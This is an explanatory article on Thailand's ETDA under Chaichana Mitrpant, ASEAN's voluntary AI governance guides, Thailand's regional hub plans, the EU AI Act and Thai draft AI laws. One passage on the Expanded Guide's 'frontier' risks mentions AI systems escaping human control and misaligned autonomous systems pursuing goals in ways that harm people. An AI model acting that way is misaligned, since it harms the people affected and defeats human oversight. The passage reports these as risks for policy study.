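# Chaichana Mitrpant on ASEAN regional AI governance and Thailand's place in it

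## Chaichana Mitrpant, his agency and the two ASEAN guides

Chaichana Mitrpant is a Thai engineer and public official who heads the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), under Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. ETDA writes the country's guidance on governing artificial intelligence (AI) and is preparing its AI law. Thailand is one of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has issued two voluntary guides on AI. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN Guide) was issued in February 2024. A January 2025 supplement (the Expanded Guide) covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. Chaichana has spoken about fitting AI governance to each country and about sharing Thai tools across the region. No public remark by him that names either guide has been found, so the guides are evidence of what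 ASEAN's governments agreed, not of what he thinks.

He came to AI from cybersecurity. His biography in GFTN's conference programme, *2025 Speakers* (2025), credits him with overseeing ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, and launching the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity-Building Center. He describes ETDA as a "Co-Creation Regulator", an agency that works with outside stakeholders to shape the digital economy. ETDA's work outside AI includes digital identity, digital platform services and standards for electronic transactions.

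ETDA has so far worked on AI mainly by advising. The Story Thailand's *ETDA to launch Thailand's first AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) on Nov 8* (2022) announced the unit that became ETDA's AI Governance Center, which ETDA is now turning into an AI Governance Practice Center. ETDA says the centre's expert fellows publish research, develop courses and offer consultation. Chaichana was ETDA's chief executive and executive director on 29 June 2026, when he gave the keynote at its AI Governance Week in Bangkok. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that ETDA had by then proposed to make its AI governance guidelines compulsory for state bodies. The guidelines are voluntary for everyone until the government approves the proposal, which would not make them compulsory for private companies.

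### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's charter bases its decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice governments negotiate until none objects. ASEAN has no parliament that can legislate for its members. On digital matters, a working group of officials drafts a text, senior officials review it, and the digital ministers endorse it at their annual meeting.

ASEAN can make binding agreements by consensus. When the ministers met in January 2025, their governments were negotiating one on digital trade, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement. But a treaty on AI would require every member to accept the same duties and write them into its own law, and a single reluctant government could delay it. Governments can accept a voluntary guide much more easily. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* links the light touch of the ASEAN Guide to differences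 among members in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024) gives a similar reason for the "flexible" approach.

In the joint statement of the January 2025 meeting, ASEAN (2025) also welcomed recommendations on online scams and a guide to making data anonymous, and acknowledged a checklist for voluntary norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. Like ASEAN's guidance on AI, all of these leave it to each government to act.

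### The ASEAN Guide

The ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide is for organisations that use "traditional" AI in commercial and "non-military or dual-use" applications. Traditional AI here means systems that recommend, filter or predict, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay. Most of the advice is for deployers, who put such systems to use, rather than the developers who build them. Adoption is voluntary, and the guide does not replace any member's law.

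Seven principles come first:

- **Transparency and explainability.** Deployers tell people when AI is in use and explain in plain terms how it reaches a decision. Where a model is too opaque for that, they can explain the outcome instead, or document that the system gives the same result in the same circumstances.
- **Fairness and equity.** Deployers test regularly for bias and correct what they find.
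- **Security and safety.** They assess risks before release, protect the system against attack and make sure that a person can step in.
- **Human-centricity.** Systems should benefit people and avoid "dark patterns", designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Data handling follows national law, Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act 2019 included.
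- **Accountability and integrity.** Deployers answer for the decisions their systems make.
- **Robustness and reliability.** Systems cope with errors and unexpected input.

A four-part framework turns these principles into management practice. Internal governance covers who oversees AI in an organisation, possibly an ethics board, though the drafters accept that one may be too onerous for a small firm. Operations management covers a system from defining the problem through data collection, modelling and analysis of outcomes to deployment and monitoring. Under stakeholder communication, deployers tell users that AI is involved, open channels for complaints and offer human review where a fully automated decision could affect someone significantly.

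The remaining part, on human involvement in decisions, contains the nearest thing in the Guide to a method. An organisation would apply it roughly like this:

1. It states what the system is for, such as cutting costs or making decisions more consistent, and checks that purpose against the principles and its own values.
2. It defines harm for its own sector, then estimates how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could reach. Severity takes in effects on livelihoods, markets and privacy, and whether the damage can be undone. A tool that assists medical diagnosis crosses the line into severe harm sooner than one that recommends products in an online shop.
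3. It places the system on a grid, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. Each is either low or high, which gives four boxes.
4. It converts the box into a level of risk. Low probability with low severity means minimal risk. High severity "and/or" high probability means high risk. Medium risk lies between them.
5. It chooses the human role. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor makes the diagnosis. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take over, like a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, as a shop's recommendation algorithm does.
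6. It checks that the choice is workable, since nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading, and then records the assessment and repeats it as the system changes.

Read literally, the definitions in the fourth step leave no box for medium risk. Two of the four boxes pair a high value with a low one, and the words "and/or" put both under high risk. The Guide also sets no numerical thresholds, because the drafters expect the calculation to vary by sector. Two banks could therefore place the same credit model at different risk levels and both claim to follow the Guide. The drafters do recognize a weakness in the human safeguard, which is that a reviewer who is used to a system being right may click "approve" out of habit and miss an occasional error.

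The Guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies apply the Guide, and raise public awareness. None of these five recommendations calls for an AI law, though the one on research includes AI sandboxes, in which developers can pilot a product under the authorities' supervision before launch. At regional level, the Guide proposed a working group on AI governance, an adaptation of the Guide to generative AI, and a collection of practical examples from organisations in the region. The first two were in place within a year.

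### The Expanded Guide

The text on generative AI has a different reader. ASEAN wrote it for policymakers at the regional level, and it contains no recommendations to national governments. It takes over six risks from the ASEAN Guide:

- plausible, human-sounding mistakes
- false information and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential data
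- the spread of biases embedded in training data

A separate passage covers "frontier" risks from more advanced systems. Generative AI could give malicious actors information useful for making biological or other weapons. Humans could lose control of AI systems. A system working on its own could also be misaligned, pursuing its goals in a way that harms people. The guide reports a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control, and it advises continued study. That judgement dates from 2024 or earlier.

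The recommendations fall into nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Work out how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users should share responsibility, perhaps in a voluntary framework |
| Data | Pool good datasets in the region's languages and seek a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write guidelines on safety practice and agree what developers should disclose, on the model of food labels |
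| Incident reporting | Settle what counts as an AI incident and how organisations should track and report it |
| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Encourage rewards for finding vulnerabilities, share knowledge of attacks and write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share practice on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material |
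| Safety and alignment research and development | Bring researchers together and identify regional priorities |
| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use and run public education |

Most of these proposals would have ASEAN convene people, share practice or agree on terms. The proposed work on testing and assurance goes further, since an agreed list of tools would let a company in one country present results that officials in another already understand. In safety and alignment research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe and in line with human aims, ASEAN's role is to host discussion. The drafters suggest linking national AI safety institutes so that members do not duplicate each other's work, but they do not propose a regional laboratory or research budget.

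After a feasibility study, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, according to slides on ASEAN's AI strategy by Superamanian (2026). As of May 2026, the plan was to set up the network before the end of the year.

### Who wrote them, and Thailand's part

Singapore did most of the steering on both guides, although their formal position is that all member states developed them collaboratively, in keeping with ASEAN's practice of working by consensus. *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a page by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that the authority led the development of the ASEAN Guide, in consultation with member states, partner countries and industry. The guide's content also reflects Singapore's role. Its risk assessment template is adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator,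 and two of its six use cases come from Singaporean government bodies, while none comes from a Thai organisation.

Singapore's influence is just as clear in the Expanded Guide. IMDA chaired the working group that developed it, which began in March 2024. MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025), a statement by Singapore's digital ministry, adds that the group adapted IMDA's own framework for generative AI for the region. The guide's nine policy areas are the nine headings of that framework. These accounts come from Singapore, which has reason to present its chairmanship well, but the overlap between the texts supports them. The drafters also consulted experts from the consulting firm Accenture, whose internal AI programme is one of the guide's four use cases.

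Cambodia's role was smaller. It hosted the retreat where the working group was formed and, on 17 October 2024, a consultation workshop on the draft, attended by representatives of the ten states that were then ASEAN members. A Cambodian official said at the workshop that each member was gathering comments from its own stakeholders. The Phnom Penh Post credits the working group with the draft and does not identify Cambodia as the lead author.

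Thailand did host the ministers' meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, and its digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, chaired it. He had been vice-chair of the Singapore meeting that endorsed the ASEAN Guide, according to ASEAN's joint statement (2024). In Bangkok the ministers welcomed the Expanded Guide, whose drafting Singapore had led. ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) also widened the working group's remit to include AI safety, laws, regulations and standards.

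Thailand's one documented contribution to the content of the Expanded Guide is ThaiLLM, a project to build an open-source language model trained on Thai text, at a cost to the government of about 3 million US dollars. Member states submitted the use cases, and this one came from Thailand's Big Data Institute and its partners. ETDA is not listed as a partner or named anywhere else in the guide. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers*, Singapore's minister, Teo (2025), thanked Thailand for hosting and credited it with leading the working group on online scams, but named no Thai role in the group on AI.

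ETDA may still have contributed to either guide. Every ASEAN member took part in the consultations, and ETDA would be a natural source of comments because it writes Thailand's AI guidance. But the guides do not list national delegates, and the Singaporean accounts do not identify the Thai officials involved. It remains unknown whether Chaichana or his staff commented on a draft, or what they asked for.

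## The case for shared principles and separate national rules

Chaichana gave his clearest account of how AI governance should vary between countries in his keynote on 29 June 2026, the first day of ETDA's AI Governance Week. The speech's title, according to a Thai-language ETDA release carried by ThaiPR.NET (2026), ends with "Building AIGPC as a Regional Hub". The AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) is the planned successor to ETDA's AI Governance Center (AIGC).

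Chaichana compared governance to traditional Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. According to GovInsider, he argued that no single framework can work for all organisations, industries and countries because they face different risks from AI. By the same reasoning, if a bank and a school need different rules, a uniform law for Thailand would also fit badly. His argument still allows for mandatory rules, and at the same event he spoke of binding Thai state agencies to ETDA's guidelines.

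He also said that turning ethical principles into governance that works in different sectors is now harder than writing them. He gave the example of a student who used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and then passed it around. Few people would dispute the principle that the student broke, but teachers need to know how to prevent such cases and what to do after one. ETDA responded with a pilot programme that has trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and simplified its generative AI guidelines for classroom use. It also wrote a playbook that teachers, parents and students use to look for the risks of bringing AI into their school.

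Urs Gasser, a dean at the Technical University of Munich, and Constanze Albrecht drew a similar lesson from helping ETDA design the original AI Governance Clinic. The university's notice, *Insights from building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand*, calls moving from abstract principles to practice "far from trivial", particularly where resources are scarce. Gasser also spoke on the day of the keynote, so he supports the view as ETDA's partner, not as an independent judge.

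Chaichana announced a plan for the AIGPC to develop governance tools, training and international partnerships that suit Thailand, and to share them across ASEAN. In the reported parts of his speech, he did not explain how one country's rules should connect with another's, but ETDA has written about that at more length.

### ETDA's argument against a single regional law

A week before the keynote, in Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026), ETDA had already promised to help countries in the region adapt AI governance to their own circumstances without copying any one country. The position is therefore the agency's as much as Chaichana's. ETDA gave the full argument on 21 July 2026 in a Thai-language review of the week, carried by the news site RYT9 (2026). Put in order, it runs like this:

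1. AI models, data, services and their effects cross borders, so no country can govern AI alone.
2. Trust in AI therefore has to rest on principles that many countries accept and can use to coordinate their work.
3. Countries differ in law, institutions, culture, language, digital readiness and public expectations, so none can simply copy a framework from elsewhere.
4. A law achieves little if officials, managers, developers and users lack the understanding or the tools to apply it, and a law that fits today's risks may miss tomorrow's.
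5. The region therefore does not need one law. It has more need of a place where countries can learn from each other and develop approaches that connect.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. By itself, the first step would support a common law at least as well, because without one a company could base a service in the country with the weakest rules and sell it in the others. National differences are a good reason not to impose identical rules on every country, but a weaker reason to reject a short binding minimum that leaves the rest to national law. ETDA's argument leaves room for such a minimum. The fourth step applies as much to national laws as to regional ones, including the law Thailand is drafting.

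ETDA is also vague about what it would mean for approaches to connect. The usual term is interoperability, which means that work done to comply with one country's rules also counts towards complying with another's. In a demanding version, an Indonesian regulator would accept an impact assessment or test result that a company had prepared for Thai regulators, which would save the company a good deal of work. In a loose version, officials would use the same terms and exchange information at conferences, which would save companies very little work.

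Something close to ETDA's arrangement already exists. Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, calls it a "two-level order" in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). ASEAN's guides set a voluntary baseline for the whole region, and member states have added contrasting national approaches, including a comprehensive statute in Vietnam and a draft bill in Thailand. ETDA takes its shared principles from UNESCO and the OECD, and Chaichana does not cite the ASEAN guides either. This choice may make little difference in substance, because Liu finds that the guides converge substantially with the UNESCO and OECD frameworks. But Liu is describing what governments have done, and their choice of separate approaches is not evidence that such approaches work better.

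The plan to share Thai tools appears to conflict with the massage comparison, because if governance has to fit each country, a tool made for Thailand should be of limited use in Laos. ETDA's impact assessment playbook offers a possible way to reconcile the two. It adapts UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for working out whom an AI system could harm and how to prevent it. An organisation sets its goal, identifies the people with a stake in the system, assesses the risks and plans safeguards before use. It then decides who is responsible and monitors the results once the system is running. A ministry in Vientiane could follow the same steps under Lao law and arrive at different answers.

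UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology works in much the same way for a whole country. A government uses it to review areas such as infrastructure, data governance and skills. The Nation reported that seven of the ten states then in ASEAN were using it, including Thailand. Shared procedures like this are easier to agree on than shared rules, but they resolve fewer differences, since two governments can complete the same assessment and still demand different safeguards for the same product.

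### What Thailand already provides

Thailand has hosted two large meetings on the subject. The first was UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. Sources differ on how many countries attended. IPST's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025), a copy of ETDA's press release, gives 104, while The Thaiger's news report *UNESCO* gives 88. A closing release carried by Quamnet reports more than 100 countries and over 1,000 participants.

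The second was AI Governance Week 2026, which ran from 29 June to 3 July and was the second of its kind. ETDA counted more than 1,000 people at the venues and more than 24,000 online, with 77 speakers from 53 organisations in 51 sessions. Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops on using AI safely. Other sessions covered red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Foreign participants included Davor Orlic of the AI research centre IRCAI, who joined a panel on putting global frameworks into practice (IRCAI, 2026). It is not clear from the totals how many people came from other ASEAN countries, or whether any participant's organisation changed its practice afterwards.

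The training helps neighbours more directly. GovInsider reported that a master class for policymakers, part of the AI Visionaries Programme, would bring participants from ten countries to Bangkok. The class had begun before the keynote. According to NSTDA, Thailand's national science agency, the group visited the country's electronics and computing research centre on 24 June 2026. The agency describes the visit as part of a pilot and names nine countries: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Maldives, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Six of them belong to ASEAN. The visitors saw a supercomputer, a Thai language model and a laboratory that tests AI products against standards. A smaller country might find the laboratory most useful, because testing rules have little effect if there is nowhere to run the tests.

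Thailand also offers its methods online. The AIGPC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, organised a free 90-minute masterclass on Thailand's experience, and ITU lists Chaichana as the speaker on the foundations of AI governance. The class teaches a three-part Thai framework in which an organisation prepares its governance structure, then sets a strategy and decides how to manage risk, and finally governs the daily operation of its AI services. The panel's cases come from Thai education, trade and finance. The course is introductory, so it can spread the framework widely but can do little to help a regulator apply it.

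The impact assessment playbook exists, but it is very new. Thailand4's *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026) gave 30 June as the launch date, and three weeks later ETDA was describing the playbook as a working tool. It is unclear whether any organisation outside Thailand has used it.

### What Thailand has announced

The AIGPC's start is harder to date because Thai officials have announced it more than once. Prasert Jantararuangtong, then digital minister, formally proposed a regional centre at the UNESCO forum on 24 June 2025, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum*. A day later, ETDA published news of the centre's "official launch". ETDA added that Thailand's prime minister and UNESCO's director-general had agreed to make the centre a regional partner in carrying out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The centre would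 run training and certification programmes and conduct research.

A year later Chaichana still spoke of the change from AIGC to AIGPC as something yet to happen, and ETDA was restructuring the unit for its regional role. In *Thai PM Calls for 3 AI Governance Principles at World AI Conference*, an account of a 2026 speech in Shanghai by the next prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, Thailand's Public Relations Department wrote that the country was "establishing" the centre. In practice, the AIGC has begun to hold conferences and courses under the new name, but the larger regional institution is still a plan.

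ETDA also wants the AIGPC, which already has a partnership with UNESCO, to become a UNESCO Category 2 centre. A member state funds and runs such a centre, which works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of the organisation. ETDA expects the process to continue into early 2028, with feasibility studies, committee reviews and an evaluation by UNESCO.

Thailand made its most recent offer on 7 July 2026, when the current digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, proposed at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that the country serve as a real-world "AI Governance Sandbox". Governments, companies, academics and civil society would test governance frameworks there together and share what they learned, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). Most sandboxes test products rather than rules. The minister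 linked the idea to interoperable approaches and to the danger that AI governance could fragment, so he came closer to addressing how national rules fit together than Chaichana did in his reported remarks. He presented the proposal at another Geneva meeting the next day, as Thairath Online's *Chaiyachonok Presents Vision at WSIS Forum 2026* (2026) reports.

Seven weeks later the government had still not decided to build a sandbox. MLex's *Thailand digital agency weighs AI governance sandbox, 5G-Advanced upgrade* (2026) reports that the National Digital Economy and Society Commission discussed one on 24 August. The version it discussed was much smaller than the one in Geneva. The digital ministry would test guidelines for government use of AI with the agencies it supervises, and other countries had no evident role.

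ETDA also plans to expand training inside Thailand, where it has a first group of 40 trainers and aims to reach 3,000 executives by 2027.

### A regional hub as a national ambition

Thai officials speak openly about what the country stands to gain. Chaichana said in June that AI Governance Week would strengthen Thailand's "role as a regional hub for Responsible AI and AI Governance". Before the UNESCO forum, Prasert said in Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub* that the country sought to become a "learning hub". Chaichanok wants trust in AI to be a national competitive advantage. On the day of the keynote, he said the AIGPC would let Thailand help set the region's direction instead of only receiving guidance from abroad.

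He backed this with international rankings that put Thailand a respectable eleventh in the world for the effectiveness of its AI governance and seventeenth for its governance environment. The country's two best results were not for governance but for social acceptance of AI, where it came second, and inclusive development of AI, where it came fifth.

A neighbouring government could reasonably suspect that an offer of shared learning is also a bid for influence. ETDA answered in its July review that Thailand provides common ground on which each country can adapt international principles to its own conditions, and does not set standards for others to follow. ETDA also said it was not announcing that Thailand is the leader, although the review's title describes a path to leadership in AI governance.

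ETDA's reply is correct about formal power, because Thailand cannot impose a standard in a body that works by consensus. But a country can shape its neighbours' rules without imposing them, as Singapore did when its framework became the basis for ASEAN's guidance on generative AI. Officials who learn impact assessment from a Thai playbook may well use its categories in their own countries. Chaichanok, who spoke of helping to set the direction, was more candid about this kind of influence than ETDA was in its reply.

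The hub has some outside support. The Thaiger reports, citing the head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, that UNESCO sees the AIGPC as a regional centre for building skills in ASEAN. But UNESCO is ETDA's partner in the project, and it gave this view around the time of the launch, before the centre had done much regional work.

ETDA also has an interest in the argument itself. The AIGPC would help governments fit general principles to eleven legal systems, and they would need less of that help under a single regional law. This is a reason to check ETDA's claims about its reach, but it does not make the premise about national differences false. The US-ASEAN Business Council and The Asia Group gave much the same reason for ASEAN's light-touch approach, though both work with companies that have their own grounds for preferring it.

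## The case for binding rules: the EU AI Act and Thailand's own draft law

The European Union chose a single binding law for all its members, an arrangement that ETDA thinks ASEAN can do without. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. ETDA used the EU's framework as the model for its early drafts of a Thai AI law.

### How the EU AI Act works

The Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate scraping of online images to build facial recognition databases.

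The next level down, high-risk AI, is legal. It covers uses that can seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans, examining visa applications and sorting CVs. The company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Before selling the system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data, document how it works, and build in activity logs and a way for people to oversee it. The deployer then carries out that oversight.

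Below this level, companies' main duty is to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Most AI used in Europe, such as spam filters, falls into the lowest level, for which the Act has no rules. General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are often built into other products, come under separate rules on transparency and copyright. Developers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

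INNOQ's *Article 99* sets out three tiers of fines. A company that engages in a prohibited practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%, and for giving false information to the authorities it is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains.

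The Act also reaches beyond Europe. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

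| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for some existing systems that generate content |
| Ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
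| High-risk uses in listed fields, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so their costs and benefits are still a matter of prediction.

### The argument for a binding ASEAN agreement

In *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, an essay in Modern Diplomacy, the Philippine political science graduate Kyle Dane Ballogan argues for a binding agreement in Southeast Asia. In Ballogan's view, voluntary guidance has left AI oversight uneven. Singapore leads the region in AI readiness, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos score far lower and lack the money, institutions or skills to put the ASEAN guides into practice. Disinformation campaigns, data flows and cyberattacks also cross borders. A government with few specialists has little influence over a foreign AI company,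 but ASEAN's members would have more if they all enforced the same duties.

This argument's strength is that it starts from the same fact as ETDA's. ETDA reasons that because countries differ so much, the region does not need one law. Ballogan sees those differences as a reason for a common safety net. He proposes that ASEAN, like the EU, phase in the duties and provide technical help, with Laos getting longer to comply than Singapore. He also wants rules that vary with risk, which would leave most AI alone.

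Ballogan cites the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution, a 2002 treaty on smoke from land and forest fires, as a precedent. It shows that ASEAN governments can accept binding duties on a problem that crosses borders. But Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify the treaty until 2014, so for its first decade the treaty did not bind the member that mattered most. An AI treaty could have the same problem if the country hosting a harmful service did not join.

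Enforcement would also be harder than in Europe. In the EU, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rest of the Act. Law360's *Comparing EU, Southeast Asia Approaches to AI Regulation* (2024) points out that Southeast Asia has no regional body as strong, and that its market is less integrated. An ASEAN treaty would therefore depend on national regulators, including the weak ones whose limits are part of Ballogan's case. Technical help could strengthen them over time, but the treaty would have to fund it.

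Ballogan hoped that the Philippines would start the work as ASEAN's chair in 2026 and that Singapore would continue it in 2027. Martin Romualdez, a former speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, had said in January 2024 that his country would present ASEAN in 2026 with a regulatory framework based on a bill in its own Congress.

### Chaichana's remarks on Europe and Brazil

In April 2024, a month after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, Chaichana told the Bangkok Post that ETDA and Thammasat University had studied regulation in Europe and Brazil for almost two years (*Policymakers set to prepare more AI rules*). In the reporter's paraphrase, they found that Europe and Brazil "have managed to prohibit high risk AI" while promoting AI through sandboxes and incentives.

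This statement is wrong about the EU Act, which prohibits a short list of practices and permits high-risk uses under conditions. The statement was also premature, since the Act was not yet in force and Brazil had only a bill. The mistake may come from the paraphrase. Thailand's own 2022 draft already treated prohibited and high-risk AI as separate categories, so ETDA is unlikely to have missed the distinction after two years of study. But a reader who took the sentence literally would think European companies could no longer use AI to screen loan or job applications.

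Chaichana was clearer about timing and argued for waiting. He said that Thai regulators felt "no need to urgently impose strong comprehensive AI regulations", that start-ups preferred to regulate themselves, and that consumers were worried about scams and deepfakes. He added that Thailand could learn from the effects of enforcement in other major countries. His argument leaves open what Thailand should do afterwards. Because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI, Thailand will not be able to learn from their enforcement before 2028.

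### Five years of Thai drafts

Thailand began with something close to the European model. In *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat of the Thailand Development Research Institute describe a 2022 draft royal decree that would have required operators of high-risk AI, such as facial recognition surveillance, to register with the government and meet safety standards. The decree would also have prohibited some uses and penalised violations. The researchers warn that very strict rules could hold back local developers and leave the country more dependent on foreign AI.

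ETDA's 2023 bill put more weight on promoting innovation. It provided for sandboxes, data sharing, certified standards and clearer contracts between AI suppliers and their customers. A compensation fund would have paid for damage where nobody could be held responsible. *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand* (Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, 2025) compares the two Thai drafts with the EU Act and concludes that Thailand gives more weight to business growth and offers fewer safeguards for fundamental rights. It recommends that Thailand borrow more from the EU.

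By November 2024 the government had lost interest in passing either draft soon. Yoo's *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush* (2024) quotes Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA's AI Governance Center, as saying that a law was "four or five years" away. He said generative AI had changed the global discussion and Thailand now wanted to maximise its benefits. Microsoft, Huawei and other companies had recently announced large data centres in the country. Instead of a law, the authorities were issuing guidelines on subjects such as buying AI and redesigning jobs around it.

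The pause lasted about six months. On 2 May 2025 ETDA presented new principles for an AI law, which Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes in detail. ETDA said it had modelled the earlier drafts on the EU's framework and now needed to adapt them to Thai conditions. Under the new principles, regulators in each sector would decide which uses were prohibited or high-risk. A provider that ignored risk management standards would not automatically break the law, but could be liable if harm resulted. ETDA was also considering giving individuals the right to know when an organisation had used AI, receive an explanation and contest the decision.

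Sak had changed his assessment by June 2025. He now said that guidelines alone might not be enough as the technology became more complex (The Nation, *Thailand's AI bill prioritises responsible use and rights protection*, 2025).

ETDA released a full draft in July 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the release to 2 July and Baker McKenzie (2026) to 9 July. The text was evidently available before 9 July, because Tun-atiruj's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* (2026) described it on 7 July. The consultation ran from 9 July to 14 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closes consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

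Like the EU Act, the draft sets levels of risk and reaches abroad. It would apply to any action involving AI that affects people in Thailand, and foreign providers would need a local representative. The biggest difference is in how a company finds out whether its product is high-risk. The EU Act lists uses, while the Thai draft names broad fields, such as health, energy, transport and national security, and leaves it to a later royal decree to designate the systems. The government could update a decree more quickly than a statute, but until it issues one, companies cannot tell what they would have to do. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) adds that the draft gives little guidance on what counts as adequate prevention and does not clearly name a single regulator.

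Thailand's draft goes further than the European law in some ways, although its fines are much lower, at 1 million to 5 million baht. It would make companies liable for damage caused by AI even if they had not been negligent, a question that the EU leaves to other laws. The only defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order. A planned national committee could require companies to process data inside Thailand for AI services of national importance, and courts could order internet providers to block a system.

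ETDA still has to revise the draft, and the ministry must then take it to the Cabinet before it goes through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia expects enactment to take six months to two years. But in September Pachara Naripthaphan argued in the Thai news outlet Post Today (2026) that the country should use existing laws first and need not hurry to pass strict new ones. ETDA was still pushing the bill on 18 November, according to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

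Binding rules may reach Thai state agencies sooner. In June 2026 Chaichana said of ETDA's AI governance guideline, "Once approved, it will transition from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework". GovInsider took the remark from the Bangkok Post, which reported that ETDA hoped to start enforcement within months. There is no public sign that the government has approved the proposal. In late August officials were still discussing whether to use a sandbox to test guidelines for government use of AI, which suggests that no general duty was in place yet.

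### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Bangkok builds software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The company uses the software to hire its own staff and sells it to a retailer in Germany.

| | ASEAN Guide | Thai draft law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force in December 2026 | None | None until enacted | Binding, but high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
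| Is the tool high-risk? | The company decides | Only if a royal decree covers it | Yes |
| Main tasks | Assess the harm, test for bias, tell applicants about the AI, choose a suitable human role | If high-risk, manage risks, appoint capable overseers, keep logs for at least six months, report unforeseen risks | Assess risks, check data quality, document the system, log its activity, design it for human oversight |
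| If the company does nothing | No penalty | Possible fines and orders to fix or suspend the system, plus liability for damage | Possible fines once the duties apply |

Under the ASEAN Guide, the company would probably grade the tool as high-risk, because the Guide counts effects on livelihoods toward the severity of harm. It would then let the software recommend candidates and leave the decision to a person. But a company that wanted to automate its rejections could grade the harm as low, and ASEAN could do nothing about it. Thailand's data protection law would apply in either case.

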